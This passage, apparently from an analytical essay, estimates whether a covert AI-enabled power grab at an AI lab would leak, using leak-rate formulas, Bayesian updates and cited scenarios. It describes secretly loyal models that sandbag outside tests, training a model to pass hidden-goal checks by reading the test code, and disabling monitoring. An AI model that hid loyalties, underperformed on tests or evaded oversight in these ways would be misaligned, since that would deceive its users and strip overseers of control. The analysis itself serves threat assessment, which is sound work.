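Grimes's method, which assumes that a secret had an even chance of coming out by the time it did, also works for OpenAI. If 400 people knew about the theft from OpenAI's internal forum for 15 months, each had roughly a 0.2 per cent chance per year of exposing it, about eight times his highest estimate. At that rate, a group of five would have only a 1 per cent chance of exposure in a year. Musk's bid for OpenAI, which at least seven people kept quiet for 67 months, implies a much higher rate of nearly 2 per cent per person per year, which would give the group about a 9 per cent chance of exposure in a year.

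The model behind the skeptical argument suggests that a five-person plot would probably stay secret for a year. Its leak rates come only from secrets that got out, so they are too high for secrets in general. But they may be too low for a power grab, because insiders would have more reason to talk about one than about a hack or a boardroom quarrel.

The risk of exposure increases if the plotters have to recruit. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed his formula for groups that change size so that it adds up the risks from each period. At the rate for the forum theft, growing from five people to 50 would raise a group's yearly chance of exposure from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent.

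Both models treat each person's decision as independent. Grimes kept this assumption in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. OpenAI's exit agreements showed how it can fail, because hundreds of people stayed silent under the same threat. Suppose that a shared fear or loyalty silences everybody half the time, and that the other half of the time each person independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping quiet. Each person then keeps quiet 95 per cent of the time on average, but a secret among 30 people survives 52 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent if their decisions were fully independent. For five people, the figure rises only from 77 to 80 per cent. Correlated silence therefore weakens the skeptic's argument most for large groups, where that argument seemed strongest.

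### How AI could reduce the number of people who know

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and two colleagues reject the first step of the skeptic's argument. They argue that sufficiently advanced AI could replace the workers needed to build a private army. They agree that people who tried this in the past could hardly have kept it secret, because they needed many workers for a long time.

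In the scenario most relevant here, a lab's chief executive replaces the engineers with AI systems that follow his orders. He then has them make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, so that they appear to serve their users while working for him. That generation trains its successors to be loyal as well. Eventually the army or the government relies on such models, and he can use them to take control. According to the paper, a chief executive could start this process "without any humans knowing". Nobody else would then know about the plan, so only he could leak it.

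A lab's leaders might also be able to hide how capable their models were. When the report came out, no law required them to disclose what a model could do if only their own staff used it. A secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on outsiders' tests.

All this depends on AI that can do the engineers' work without supervision. According to the April 2025 paper, making a prominent model secretly loyal without anyone noticing would have been very difficult at the time, because it required too much technical work. Models have improved greatly in the 20 months since, so that finding is less reassuring now.

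A chief executive might still want some human allies. In a footnote to its scenario, AI Futures Project considers whether a small group would be more likely to succeed than one person. A group would have access to more of the company's systems and leave fewer people outside the plot to report it, but powerful AI might make allies unnecessary. The project adds that many dictators have used helpers who knew little of the overall plan. This is a problem for the skeptic's second step, because an engineer who gives the boss access to a database may have helped a plot without having anything to tell a reporter.

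In 2025, a writer on an internet forum described how a lab might hide an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves extremely fast because AI systems do most of the research on their successors. A secret intelligence explosion could give a few people the means to attempt a power grab. The writer imagined a small team of researchers directing thousands of AI workers. The lab could watch everything these workers did and erase their memories, and none of them could go home and call a journalist. The lab could also split its remaining human employees into separate projects so that few of them saw the whole effort, and move the people it had replaced to other teams, since a wave of dismissals would attract attention.

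If an employee raised the alarm, the public might dismiss the warning as more hype about an unreleased model. The writer still considered a secret intelligence explosion somewhat unlikely.

Separating projects is probably the weakest part of this plan while labs still employ thousands of people. OpenAI's limits on who can read what on Slack haven't kept company news out of the press. But there is much less gossip to contain if only a few dozen people work on the most advanced models.

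In his essay for the AI Futures Project on training artificial general intelligence in secret, Kokotajlo predicts that only a few teams, the leadership and security staff would know what the newest systems could do. He also thinks the leaders would tell the US president, even if their intentions were bad, because a whistleblower could otherwise alarm him into shutting the project down. A president who was already a partner would see the whistleblower as a traitor, and the White House could help suppress or discredit the story.

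His precedent is the Manhattan Project. Its leaders tried hard to hide it from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding, yet Soviet spies found out about it. The project also employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were building, which shows how well separating workers can protect a secret. But wartime censorship helped, and nearly all of the workers supported the cause.

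A secret shared by Kokotajlo's few dozen people would be at risk of leaking. If 30 people each had a 95 per cent chance of keeping quiet, at least one would probably talk. The plotters would need to be extremely loyal or share a reason for silence, such as a government that treated whistleblowers as traitors. But involving the White House would mean telling officials who have rivals, ambitions and friends in the press, and presidents have rarely managed to stop their own staff from leaking.

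### What plotters would struggle to hide

Advanced AI needs a great deal of electricity and enormous data centers visible in satellite photographs, so an outside analyst might notice if a lab were running far more computers than its customers could be using. But the computers that run a lab's internal AI workers look just like those that serve its customers. The analyst might conclude that the lab was doing a lot of research, which everybody already assumes. Making an existing model secretly loyal would probably take much less computing power than training it did, and the cost could easily go unnoticed among the lab's ordinary expenses.

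Labs also need investors, who want to see products and growing sales, so it is difficult to hide a whole research program for years. OpenAI could hardly have raised $40 billion in 2025 if ChatGPT had been a secret. Investor pressure does less to expose a plot inside a company that sells ordinary products, since the lab could keep its best model to itself and earn money from weaker ones. If the lab's shares trade publicly, auditors and securities lawyers also check whether its accounts are accurate, but the accounts would not show what the chief executive had asked a model to do.

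The researchers' bargaining power is a more serious obstacle to a covert power grab, because people a lab can't easily replace can question a strange request or refuse it. They lose this power as AI takes over their work, so the protection is weakest in the situation Forethought describes. The plotters would be most exposed before then, when they still needed researchers who understood the models well enough to notice tampering.

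In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Davidson himself gave what may be the best reason to expect detection. Even if nobody talks, a secretly loyal model is itself evidence. The lab has records of its training data, and employees or customers may test the model in ways the plotters didn't foresee. If somebody stores a copy, a researcher could examine it with a better method five years later. Davidson thought that for most of an intelligence explosion, a company considering such a plan would conclude that it might get caught.

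He also said plotters would ideally have the cooperation of both the team that gives a model its personality and values and the team that checks it for hidden goals. The first team could manage alone if it could read the second team's test code, because it could then train the model to pass. Labs can make this harder by keeping the two teams apart. Separating projects can therefore help colleagues catch plotters, although it also helps plotters hide from other employees.

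The formula pⁿ assumes that secrets escape only through people, but testing a model could expose a plot even if all the plotters kept quiet. The test would have to be good enough, and the plotters might have better AI than the testers. They might also delete the training records, though a gap in the records could itself look suspicious.

Forethought also recommends that labs set up their AI systems to alert independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup. If this worked, replacing employees with AI would no longer reduce the number of potential informers. A chief executive could order staff to switch the alerts off, but at least one employee would then know about the order.

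### A power grab compared with the leaked cases

| | Leaked cases | Covert power grab | Chance of a leak, compared with the leaked cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the know | Five insiders at the least, thousands at the most | One person to a few dozen | Lower |
| Motive to speak | Conscience, a grievance or a lost argument | Very strong for anyone outside the plot, weak for the plotters | Higher if an outsider notices |
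| Penalty for speaking | Loss of a job, equity or reputation | The same, plus prosecution or revenge | Lower |
| Documents | Messages, contracts and memos | Few messages, but computer logs and the model itself | Uncertain |
| Whether outsiders would believe it | Usually, and the company often confirmed it | Probably not without strong proof | Lower |

A leak looks less likely on three of the five points, but motive could outweigh all the others. Many people who would never risk $2 million to complain about a safety test might well risk it to prevent a dictatorship. We can't infer much about how they would behave from the leaked cases, because the stakes there were so much smaller.

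However, plotters would choose accomplices who wanted the plot to succeed, and would offer them a share of the power. The most likely source of a leak is therefore a bystander, such as an engineer who finds that someone has switched off part of a monitoring system. The engineer would not have a strong motive to speak until they had worked out what this meant, and there are many innocent explanations. A sensible employee would probably ask a manager first, which might warn the plotters.

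An accomplice who changed sides would know much more, but would also be confessing to a crime. Prosecutors can offer immunity, so an accomplice who expected the plot to fail would have good reason to go to them early, while one who expected it to succeed would fear people who might soon control the police.

Leaking has also become riskier in general. OpenAI reportedly traces leaks by giving a version of ChatGPT access to employees' Slack messages and emails (The Decoder, *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*). It has also said it used its models to identify an employee accused of planting a recording device (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026).

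It is hard to say whether a power grab would leave more documents than the leaked cases did. Careful plotters would put very little in writing, but a copy of what they did write might survive, as one did of Sutskever's disappearing email. Someone who gives orders to an AI system has to type or speak them, and most systems record what they receive. An executive may be able to turn off the recording, but other people usually maintain the system and could notice.

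The biggest obstacle might be getting people to believe the leaker. The story about OpenAI's exit agreements was easy to believe because Piper had the contracts and companies are known to write harsh ones. A claim that a chief executive was secretly training models to obey only him would sound like a conspiracy theory. Even after two dozen insiders spoke to Axios in November 2026, outsiders were unsure how serious the control problems were. A lone employee with a stranger story and no documents would be much less likely to persuade anyone.

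The employee might persuade an expert with computer logs, a large set of internal messages or a copy of the model. Logs and messages are less convincing than they once were, because AI can write thousands of plausible fakes in an afternoon. A copy of the model is better evidence because experts can test it. But few employees could take one, and doing so would probably be a crime. A lab could also spread false rumors to make a true one harder to believe.

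### How far the leak record should move a reader

A reader can use Bayes' rule to work out how much the record matters by comparing how likely the record would be under each of two theories. Both theories below are about a five-person plot that lasts a year, and all the numbers are illustrative.

- Under the first theory, labs are leaky even when very few people know a secret, and the plot has an 80 per cent chance of becoming public within the year.
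- Under the second, labs leak mostly when many people know, and the chance is 20 per cent.

A reader who starts out thinking the two theories are equally likely should put the chance of exposure at 50 per cent, the average of 80 and 20.

Most of the record from 2019 to 2026 fits both theories. Chief executives' messages to thousands of employees would leak under either one, and so would many safety disputes that dozens of people knew about. Only the secrets of small groups help to distinguish the theories, and the record contains few of them. The early leak about the quarrel behind Anthropic slightly favors the first theory. Musk's bid and the directors' plan to remove Altman favor the second, as would any small group's secrets that never came out.

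Suppose the reader is generous to the skeptic and decides that the record had a 60 per cent chance of looking like this under the first theory and a 40 per cent chance under the second. Multiplying each by its starting probability of one half gives 0.30 and 0.20. The first theory's probability therefore rises from 50 per cent to 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 60 per cent. The chance of exposure becomes 0.6 × 80 per cent plus 0.4 × 20 per cent, or 56 per cent.

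Seven years of leaks have therefore changed this reader's estimate by six percentage points. A reader who gives more weight to Musk's bid might swap the 60 and the 40 and end up at 44 per cent. Neither reader has much reason to be confident about whether a small plot would come out.

Treating every leaked memo as evidence about plots would be a mistake, because it assumes that a lab where five people can keep a secret would seldom leak a message sent to 3,000. A reader who did so might use 90 and 10 per cent instead, and would finish at 74 per cent.

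The number of people in the plot matters far more than this update. If each person independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping quiet, cutting the group from 30 people to five lowers the chance of a leak from 79 per cent to 23 per cent. A reader would therefore learn more from finding out how many people a lab's leaders need to alter a model than from reading many more leaked memos.
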